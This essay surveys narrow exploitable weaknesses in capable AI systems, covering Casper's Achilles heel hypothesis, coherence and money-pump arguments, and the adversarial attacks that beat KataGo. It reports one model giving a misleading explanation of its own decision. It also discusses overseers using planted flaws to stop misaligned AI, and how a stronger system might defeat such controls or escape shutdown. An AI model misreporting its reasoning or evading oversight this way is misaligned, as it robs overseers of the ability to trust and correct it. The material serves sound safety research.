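# Narrow Exploits and the Control of Highly Capable AI Systems

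## What a narrow weakness in a capable system is

A narrow weakness is a flaw that makes an AI system fail badly in a few unusual situations but leaves its ordinary performance intact. Someone who can create such a situation has an exploit, a way to make the system act against its own goals or those of the people who run it. Engineers study these flaws to remove them. Some AI safety researchers are interested in using them, because people might have few other ways to stop a very capable system with the wrong goals.

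Researchers disagree about the extent to which such flaws persist as systems improve. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, where programs that far outplay human professionals still lose to weak opponents who know a particular trick.

### Goals, policies and adversaries

The systems at issue are goal-directed, which means that an observer can predict their behaviour well by assuming that they pick actions to bring about certain outcomes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a number. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, at equal odds. A utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome, gives +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's policy, its rule for acting in each situation, is to walk towards the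 cheese with probability 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues predict its moves in two ways, once by assuming that it pursues the cheese with some adjustable degree of skill and once by assuming that it moves at random. Goal-directedness is the average log-probability that the mouse's actual moves have under the better-informed prediction, minus the same quantity under the random one:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

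A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A clumsy agent can therefore be somewhat goal-directed.

Rare failures hardly affect this score. Suppose the mouse always reaches the cheese except when a red light comes on, which happens in one trial out of a thousand and always makes it walk the wrong way. By the same arithmetic, its score drops from 0.693 to about 0.685. Someone who controlled the light could keep the mouse from ever reaching the cheese, even though it would look thoroughly goal-directed to anyone who watched it on ordinary days.

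*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because it records only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be right, but a good fit is all an exploiter needs. Agents built on language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, seem to fit the description, at least in simple settings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had one such agent navigate a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. The agent's internal activity encoded a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map.

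Developers often instil goals through reward, a number that scores what the system does during training. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. A policy that earned high reward in training may still pursue a goal other than the one the developers intended once training ends.

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. An adversary is a person, program or other AI system that searches for those inputs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, asked whether gains in average-case performance also improve worst-case performance, and found that in Go they did not. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that image classifiers and language models also fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs.

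The worst case is much harder to measure. In a two-player game, a player's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against that player than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for Go, which has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so researchers train an adversary and measure how well it does. This can prove that a weakness exists, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a longer search might succeed where the first one failed or find a stronger attack.

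Philosophers used imaginary adversaries long before computer scientists trained real ones. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it certainly worse off. For example, a professor pays a dean $20 for each of three contract swaps and ends up with the contract he started with. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by an agent's own stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. Both ideas come with caveats that also apply to machines. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the victim know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an agent open to a sure loss may never suffer one, since it may never meet a clever bookmaker or may decline to bet.

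### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, applied this style of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with abilities at the human level, and to the superintelligence that might follow. His Achilles heel hypothesis is that success at pursuing goals does not imply freedom from decision-theoretic weaknesses in adversarial situations, and that highly intelligent systems can stably possess such weaknesses. By an Achilles heel he means a "decision theoretic delusion", a faulty way of reasoning that damages a system by the standard of its own objectives. It must meet four conditions:

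- Implantability: builders can introduce it, through the system's design or the way they train it.
- Stability: it reliably remains in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes failures in niche situations.
- Subtlety: it costs little or no performance in typical ones.

Casper gives the example of a gene that causes both a painful disorder and a love of bananas. Someone who does not know whether she carries the gene would like a banana. Eating it cannot give her the disorder, so she may as well. But if she follows the rule of doing whatever would be the best news about herself, she will abstain, because eating the banana would be evidence that she carries the gene. The rule's faults are hard to notice because acts that go along with good outcomes usually cause them. It misleads her only when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause, but an adversary who controlled what she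 learned could feed her misleading correlations. Casper suggests that training could instill the rule in a machine that learned only from what happened and never from what would have happened had it acted otherwise.

The subtlety condition excludes many exploitable flaws. An agent that refused to update its probabilities on evidence would be easy to exploit with Dutch books, but Casper does not count that refusal as an Achilles heel, because such pathological reasoning would do damage well beyond betting. Stability is the condition most open to doubt. Casper marks four of his nine candidates as being at particular risk of instability and says that none of the others is immune. A system may also lose a weakness just by learning that it has one, which it could do by reading Casper's paper.

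Casper says the hypothesis would be falsified if someone showed that builders could rarely or never produce a system at or above the level of AGI with such "obvious" failure modes. A single clear example would confirm the hypothesis, so it doesn't indicate how common these weaknesses are. Refuting it would be harder, because that would require a result covering nearly all the ways of building such a system. Casper had no AGI to examine in 2020, and he argued from paradoxes that stump people, reasoning that they might stump machines as well.

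### How it differs from other failures

A narrow weakness is a specific flaw in an otherwise capable system, not general incompetence. Wang and colleagues show how to tell the two apart. Their adversary loses to human amateurs but beats a Go program that beats human professionals. If the adversary were simply a stronger player than the program, it would beat the amateurs too, so it must be exploiting something specific to the program.

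An unwanted goal is also different from a narrow weakness. Casper retells the story of a superintelligent factory system that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. The system pursues that goal without error, so the fault lies in the goal its makers gave it. An Achilles heel would be something that led it to make fewer paperclips. Repairing that weakness without changing the goal would make the system more dangerous.

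Most ordinary software bugs have a definite location and fix. In an SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or search term, and programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its operator's. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) warns against comparing the two, because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and the available defences try to add that distinction afterwards. According to The Record, the agency said there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever properly mitigate the problem. Casper instead distinguishes Achilles heels, which lie in how a system makes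 decisions, from most adversarial inputs, which exploit low-level flaws in its learned parameters.

### Three test cases

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends. *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing* quotes Daniel Kahneman's observation that a person who has measured the lines knows they are equal but still sees one as longer. The illusion is stable, and it is subtle because the person's vision otherwise works well. It is less clear whether it impairs anyone, since Kahneman's remedy is to learn to recognise the pattern and distrust the impression, after which the person need not be fooled by it again. A flaw can therefore persist in one part of a system but stop being exploitable because another part has learned when to override it.

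Experimenters can implant some illusions in people, though the Müller-Lyer illusion arises without anyone implanting it. After a few minutes of looking back and forth between red horizontal stripes and green vertical ones, people see black-and-white stripes as tinted. *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* reports that some visual aftereffects persist for months. Images altered to mislead neural networks can also bias people's choices. In the first experiment of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, researchers briefly showed volunteers such images and asked them to choose between the true label and the false one. The volunteers chose the false label more often than when the researchers had turned the same alteration upside down. The researchers kept the exposure brief to encourage mistakes,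 and a bias under those conditions is much weaker than control over what people do.

The Go program with a blind spot easily meets most of the conditions. It plays at a superhuman level but collapses in one family of positions, and Tseng and colleagues found that the blind spot persisted despite three kinds of defence. Nobody introduced the flaw deliberately, but Casper's wording covers weaknesses that come from the approach to training, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training programs against themselves caused this one. It is less clear whether the flaw is a delusion about decisions. The program fails to represent a shape on the board that amateurs learn easily, which is closer to a failure of perception than of reasoning. Casper's definition, read strictly, therefore excludes the flaw, even though his four conditions taken alone would include it. The conditions are the more useful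 test, because an opponent who wants to win has no reason to care which kind of flaw he is exploiting.

Casper's first candidate is corrigibility, a disposition to accept shutdown or correction without resisting or seeking it. He includes it because shutdown usually ranks poorly under a system's current reward. In a footnote, he excludes a system that is unsure what its operators want and accepts shutdown because it takes their decision as evidence that it was doing something wrong. Such deference serves the system's true reward, so it is not a weakness.

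The main case is weaker than Casper acknowledges. He bases corrigibility on indifference to the off switch, but an agent that is indifferent between running and stopping loses nothing it values when it stops. Its compliance is a failure only if judged by task reward alone. This kind of off switch works because the builders shaped the system's goals around it, so nobody has to outwit the system to use it.

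### Attackers, overseers and three claims

Either an attacker or an overseer might use an exploit. An attacker wants to hijack a system that is working properly, to make it leak files or lose a game. An overseer is responsible for the system and wants to stop or restrain it when its goals have gone wrong. Casper gives both cases as reasons to study Achilles heels, since designers could prevent unintended failures and also build in reliable "failure" modes that help people keep control.

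An exploit that suits an attacker may be useless to an overseer. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker who can make 300 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. An overseer whose system has begun to do harm may get only one attempt, and even an exploit with a 90 per cent success rate would be an unreliable way to stop it. Overseers do have some advantages, since they can plant a weakness before the system goes into use and rehearse on copies. But any attacker who finds a weakness they have left in place can use it too.

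Readers of *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the forum post in which Casper presented his paper, argued about the overseer's case. One proposed "philosophical landmines", puzzles that would tie a hostile AI up in endless computation. He thought it best not to publish them and put their chance of working at about 0.1 per cent. Another replied that an AI which such puzzles could stop would probably run into them on its own, so they would barely slow down the systems worth worrying about. This is a strong objection to relying on weaknesses that a system would encounter in ordinary thinking, but it applies less to a planted weakness with a secret trigger, which the system might never come across by itself.

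The claim that narrow weaknesses can exist in a highly capable, goal-directed system is easily confused with the claim that present systems have them, but the two need different evidence. A single clear example would prove the first. The second requires testing each model against each attack, and the results go out of date as developers retrain their systems.

By far the hardest claim to support is that overseers could rely on such weaknesses against a system more capable than themselves. An exploit that works in tests on a weaker system might fail on the stronger one, which might know the literature on its own flaws. The stronger system might also build other systems to act for it, and Casper concedes that most Achilles heels would not pass to a successor by default.

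## The argument that a capable enough agent leaves nothing to exploit

Casper himself acknowledges an obvious objection to the Achilles heel hypothesis. If a person can see that a choice is bad, a more intelligent system ought to see it too. This intuition can be developed into two arguments. One relies on the system's ability to find its own errors. The other relies on the harm those errors do, which gives the system and its builders a reason to remove them.

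### Efficient agents

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the reference site Arbital, calls an agent efficient if it makes no real error that an observer can systematically predict. Efficiency is relative to the observer and the domain, so an agent could be efficient relative to a beginner but not to an expert.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but people should not expect to know in advance that its guess will be 10 per cent too high. The system could follow whatever reasoning led them to that prediction and lower its guess. Arbital compares this to share prices in a heavily traded market. Prices can be wrong, and corrections are sometimes sharp, but nobody can reliably predict 10 per cent moves in the largest American companies' shares over a month.

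An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. An ordinary chess player should assume this of a modern chess program, and conclude that a strange move by the program is better than it looks. Arbital does not claim that chess programs are efficient relative to grandmasters with hours to think, and the Go programs that lose to weak opponents are clearly not efficient relative to anyone who knows the trick that beats them.

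Companies are not efficient either. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive or drops a policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. The mistake lasted because investors could not profit from correcting it. They can profit from trading a mispriced share, and their trades correct the price. This suggests that intelligence produces efficiency only when something also rewards finding and removing errors.

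### Can an agent find and fix its own errors?

A comment on the Arbital page gives a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The first assumption is that an AI will correct any bias it knows about. The second is that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could predict it too, and would know of a bias it had not corrected, which contradicts the first assumption. So people cannot predict any of its errors.

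The proof is valid, but its assumption about self-prediction comes from a definition. If a superintelligence must beat people at everything, including foreseeing its own mistakes, then a system with a predictable blind spot is not a superintelligence, however powerful it is otherwise. Another commenter on the page objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on a system being smarter than people in every way, and that the safety problem does not become a different kind of problem once a system reaches that point. An AI could become dangerous long before the proof applied to it.

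Present language models do not seem especially good at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in various situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A separate model given the same records reached 0.28. The largest models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the smaller ones did.

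Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more self-knowledge. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different version of the question. Seeing the explanation removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let four men die when it could have swerved and killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Yet when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved to save the four women, killing four men.

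Neither experiment tested a model against people trying to break it. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on cases that closely resembled the original, but a narrow weakness appears in unusual ones. A system could therefore understand its ordinary behaviour better than any outsider and still miss such a weakness.

An adversary also has an easier search, because he needs only one flaw and may spend months looking for it, while the agent has to cover every situation it might face and has other uses for its time. A very capable agent could have copies of itself attack it to look for flaws, and they might be far better at this than people. But the agent has reason to keep searching only while it expects the search to be worth the effort, and an adversary with more at stake might search for longer.

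The assumption that an AI corrects every bias it knows about is also doubtful. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether language models correct errors in their own output as readily as they correct the same errors in someone else's. Most did not, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4 per cent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across fourteen open-source models, but adding the word "Wait" to the prompt reduced it by 89.3 per cent. The models could correct themselves but did not. Since the remedy is so simple, developers can probably train much of this blind spot away.

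Some errors would be harder to deal with because an agent can be wrong about which of its conclusions are errors. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions and received a warning about each from a reliable reviewer, who is right in 900 cases. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses one for keeping an unsound one. Using an internal signal that usually indicates sound reasoning, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50.

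The agent also has a self-assessment that uses other evidence and cannot consult the signal. This assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but it rejects 101 of the ones the agent has kept, of which 57 are sound and 44 are unsound. If the agent dropped all 101, its score would fall to 37. Agolli does not claim that any current system works this way. The example is still a problem for the proof, because an agent that acted on every criticism of itself could do worse than one that ignored some of them.

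Even a correct diagnosis does not always lead to a cure, as the failed attempts to repair the Go programs show.

### The expected-utility argument

The other argument starts from the harm a weakness does to the agent that has it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed early versions. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets the argument out premise by premise to criticise it.

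Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap that gives it something it prefers. It starts with A and $100. It pays $1 to exchange A for C, another $1 to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again, but only $97. After ten rounds it has A and $70. Bales calls an agent exploitable if someone can run a money pump like this one on it.

An agent that maximises expected utility does not have this problem. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Bales illustrates the calculation with money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. A mathematical theorem shows that an agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility so long as its preferences satisfy four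 axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
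- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, when both gambles otherwise yield the same third outcome.

Bales names the argument's three premises Exploitability, Avoidance and Informativeness, and rejects all of them. Exploitability holds that a money pump exists for agents that violate any of the four axioms. Avoidance holds that artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way. Together, these two premises imply that it will satisfy all the axioms and act as if it were maximising expected utility. Informativeness adds that knowing this would help people predict its behaviour.

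### Violations that nobody can exploit

Exploitability fails because nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, no matter how small the chance of C. If this agent would still prefer A to B when A came with a one-penny charge, it must also prefer A with the charge to every such gamble, because it prefers B to all of them.

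This agent will pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, one in a million or one in a trillion. That may be a poor bargain, but the payment does reduce the agent's risk, so the loss is not guaranteed. Bales takes the case from Gustafsson, who presents money-pump arguments as a way to defend every axiom, but Bales calls this one only "quasi-exploitation".

He also doubts that an adversary could make much use of it. Suppose an AI assigns infinite value to some outcome, and a stranger offers to bring that outcome about for £100. The AI would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could better spend the £100 pursuing the same infinite value another way, and it would probably refuse.

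In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) attacks the argument at a different axiom, arguing that an agent can safely violate completeness. He imagines someone who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither with the extra dollar, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

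Such a gap may seem easy to exploit, since an agent with no preference between two things has no reason to object to a swap. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may trade A for B and then B for A−. It would then have lost a dollar it could have kept.

Thornley replies that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it will then refuse to trade B for A−. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. The policy also protects it from every money pump for completeness. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other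 axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. Completeness also matters for shutdown. Thornley notes elsewhere that if an agent with complete and transitive preferences prefers one plan to another, it must have a preference between shutdown and at least one of them.

In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants only to model how an AI behaves, while Thornley asks whether it will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales does not develop the point. Thornley's policy shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose anything. But it requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so an adversary who could erase or falsify that memory might get the money pump working again.

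These objections weaken the expected-utility argument but give little support to the Achilles heel hypothesis, because the agents they describe fail to maximise expected utility and still leave an adversary almost nothing to exploit.

The argument also fails to be informative, because any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if an observer is free to choose the utilities. The agent that paid $3 to get back to A may have wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, in which case it got what it wanted each time. To say that someone has exploited an agent, an observer must first know something about what the agent values, for example that it cares about money and doesn't care what time it is. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others even if it rules none out.

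### Would anyone remove every weakness?

Avoidance matters most for the Achilles heel hypothesis because it is the direct claim that a capable system will not have exploitable flaws. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues for this with the example of a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a taxi trip from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Even a confused agent may notice that it has spent $150 to end up where it started. If it doesn't, its programmers may notice, or its training may penalise the waste. According to the page, an agent has the resources to eliminate any error simple enough for people to predict, and has reason to do so if the error does enough damage to be worth noticing.

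Bales agrees that this pressure exists but doubts that it would remove every exploitable preference. He points out that successful organisations have such preferences. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards vote this way, presumably because the flaw rarely does them much harm or because majority voting has other advantages.

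Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people's preferences are more complicated and so harder to keep in order. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a loosely similar pattern in language models. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changed between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer. As models grew, this share fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy.

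This finding is less helpful to an adversary than it may seem, because he needs an error he can cause reliably, and random failures don't give him one. An agent could make many random errors and still be efficient in Arbital's sense, because nobody could predict them.

Evidence of systematic inconsistency would be more useful to him, and the results are mixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every model tested made intransitive choices that random noise cannot explain, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports incoherent forecasts. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. Both findings about preferences could be right, since a ranking can fit most choices even if some of them form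 cycles.

Bales argues against Avoidance mainly by weighing the drawbacks of immunity to exploits against the benefits. An agent gains nothing from being immune to an exploit that never happens. To use a cycle in an AI's preferences, an adversary must know about it, want to exploit it and have the means, such as a supply of a rare mineral if the cycle involves one. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would also remain vulnerable to lies, threats and better-informed traders, so an adversary who could not run a money pump might try one of those instead.

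Full immunity would also take a lot of effort, which developers could instead spend on making the system better at its work. Calculating expected utility exactly also soon becomes impossible if the agent describes the world in much detail. With only 100 yes-or-no facts to consider, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible states of the world, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. An agent can approximate the calculation, and Bales accepts that this may be good enough for most purposes, but an approximation can leave errors.

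An agent might also have reasons not to remove a flaw. Suppose that an AI with the cyclic preferences from the money pump is designing its successor, and breaks the cycle by having the successor prefer A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. Casper concedes that an agent may instead use a flawed decision rule to decide whether to keep that rule, and conclude that it should switch.

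### Where the pressure is weak

Bales concludes that a weaker form of Avoidance is plausible. Pressure from developers, competition and the AI itself will push the system towards immunity from exploitation, especially in situations it often meets and those where exploitation is a serious risk. He notes that developers currently apply most of their pressure in training, so a system should behave most consistently in situations that resemble its training.

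Training could put much more pressure on some flaws than on others. Suppose that one flaw makes an agent lose 1 point and comes up once in every 100 training episodes. The average loss is 0.01 points per episode, and over a long run of training the agent has many chances to unlearn the flaw. Another flaw makes the agent lose 1,000 points but comes up once in a billion episodes, so the average loss is only a millionth of a point. If training lasts a million episodes, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the agent never meets this second flaw, and training would then do nothing directly to remove it. An adversary who knew about it could produce the situation at will, and the agent would lose 1,000 points each time.

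Grace identifies three ways in which the disadvantages of incoherence could change a real system. The agent may reform itself, the process that creates it may favour coherence, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. A flaw that nobody has triggered can survive all three, because it has not yet harmed the agent, does not show up in its makers' tests, and gives no advantage to rivals that lack it.

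Developers can increase the pressure by searching for rare failures and training on the ones they find, which makes rare situations common in training. A system might also learn a general habit of checking its decisions for mistakes, which could protect it in situations it has never met. This habit would work best against flaws that show up in explicit reasoning, such as a cycle of preferences. It would probably help less against a failure of perception like the one in the Go programs, where the system sees nothing wrong with the position until it is too late.

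Arbital allows for such exceptions. It says that a training process might produce a highly capable agent without removing one particular form of incoherence, though the flaw would last only if the agent's self-improvement also failed to remove it. It also says that deliberately building an incoherent agent, if that would make the agent safer, "might be possible, though difficult". The designers would have to stop the training, and later the agent itself, from removing the flaw.

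## Losing to weak opponents: the case of Go programs

Go programs are the best-studied example of a flaw that survives training in a very strong system. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that amateurs can beat, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

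### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible next move, as a guess at what is worth playing, and estimates the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition, called a visit, starts from the current position and works down the tree. On KataGo's own turns it follows the move with the highest value of

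V + αP√(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate over the positions explored after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and α is a constant. N is the number of positions explored from this point in the tree onwards, and n is the number explored after the move. The second term steers the search towards moves that look promising but that it has hardly examined. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

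KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the outcome closer to the actual results. Without search, the network plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans somewhere above 128 visits per move, and they ran many of their tests at 4,096.

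Every branch of the search still ends in a position that the network has to evaluate. If the network evaluates some type of position incorrectly, searching helps only when it goes deep enough to expose the mistake.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to make a particular opponent fail. To find one, Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and repeatedly played a much smaller, randomly initialized network against it. The small network learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When searching for a move, an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will play as it would itself, but the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It could do this for any position but had no access to the network's internal parameters.

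A random player would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn very little. The researchers therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones as the adversary started winning, and then gradually increased the amount of search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained an adversary against the patched program, and it found a different attack, which also worked on the unpatched program and still worked when KataGo searched deeply.

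### The cyclic attack

In a typical game, the adversary starts so badly that KataGo soon has a large lead. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates, where the group looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. With enemy stones on both sides, the ring is running out of adjacent empty points, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last of them and captures the whole ring.

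In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. At any time before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. Capturing the stones in the middle is usually enough. In games like this, KataGo's estimate tends to stay above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

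The ring shape causes the error. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 × 11 board that Black was winning, but a program they had trained gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the program's estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent. With four times as much search, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

### How well the attack works

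At 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary needed at most 14 per cent as much computation. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the figure to 10 per cent.

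Deeper search reduced KataGo's losses but did not prevent them. The adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

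With 500,000 visits, KataGo could find a winning move in eight out of ten positions against an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. The later version had trained against deeper searches and set longer traps. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture grew from 6.4 to 8.4.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. After more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it ranked among beginners. It also did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even these win rates are remarkable, since the best human players almost never beat those programs.

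A person could apply the idea more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a customised KataGo. He won again after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

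### What would count as robust

Tseng and colleagues set out to repair the flaw, and proposed three standards for judging whether a repair had worked.

A program is human-robust if it avoids the game-losing mistakes that a competent person would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. If that person would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program, without the benefit of hindsight, the program is not human-robust. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over, so the person doesn't need to know in advance where the program is weak.

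A program's training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate while using no more compute per move than the program does. For a win rate of 50 per cent, this can never exceed the compute used to train the program, because a second copy would win half the games. The May 2024 version of KataGo took about 41,511 GPU-days to train, and an adversary that took 3,671 GPU-days beat it in 56 per cent of games. KataGo's robustness at the 50 per cent level is therefore at most 9 per cent of its training compute, and it could be lower, since nobody knows whether an attack that needs less compute exists.

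Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers played each program against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their limited copies.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first repair. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-built positions that contained rings, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days and got its win rate back up to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits.

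Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, from December 2023 and May 2024, that had received more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary used a narrower form of the cyclic attack. Another used a different method, which the researchers call the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule.

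Wu then added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91 per cent to zero at 512. In response, the researchers retrained an older adversary for 293 GPU-days, and it learned to beat the updated program by building a larger, oblong ring.

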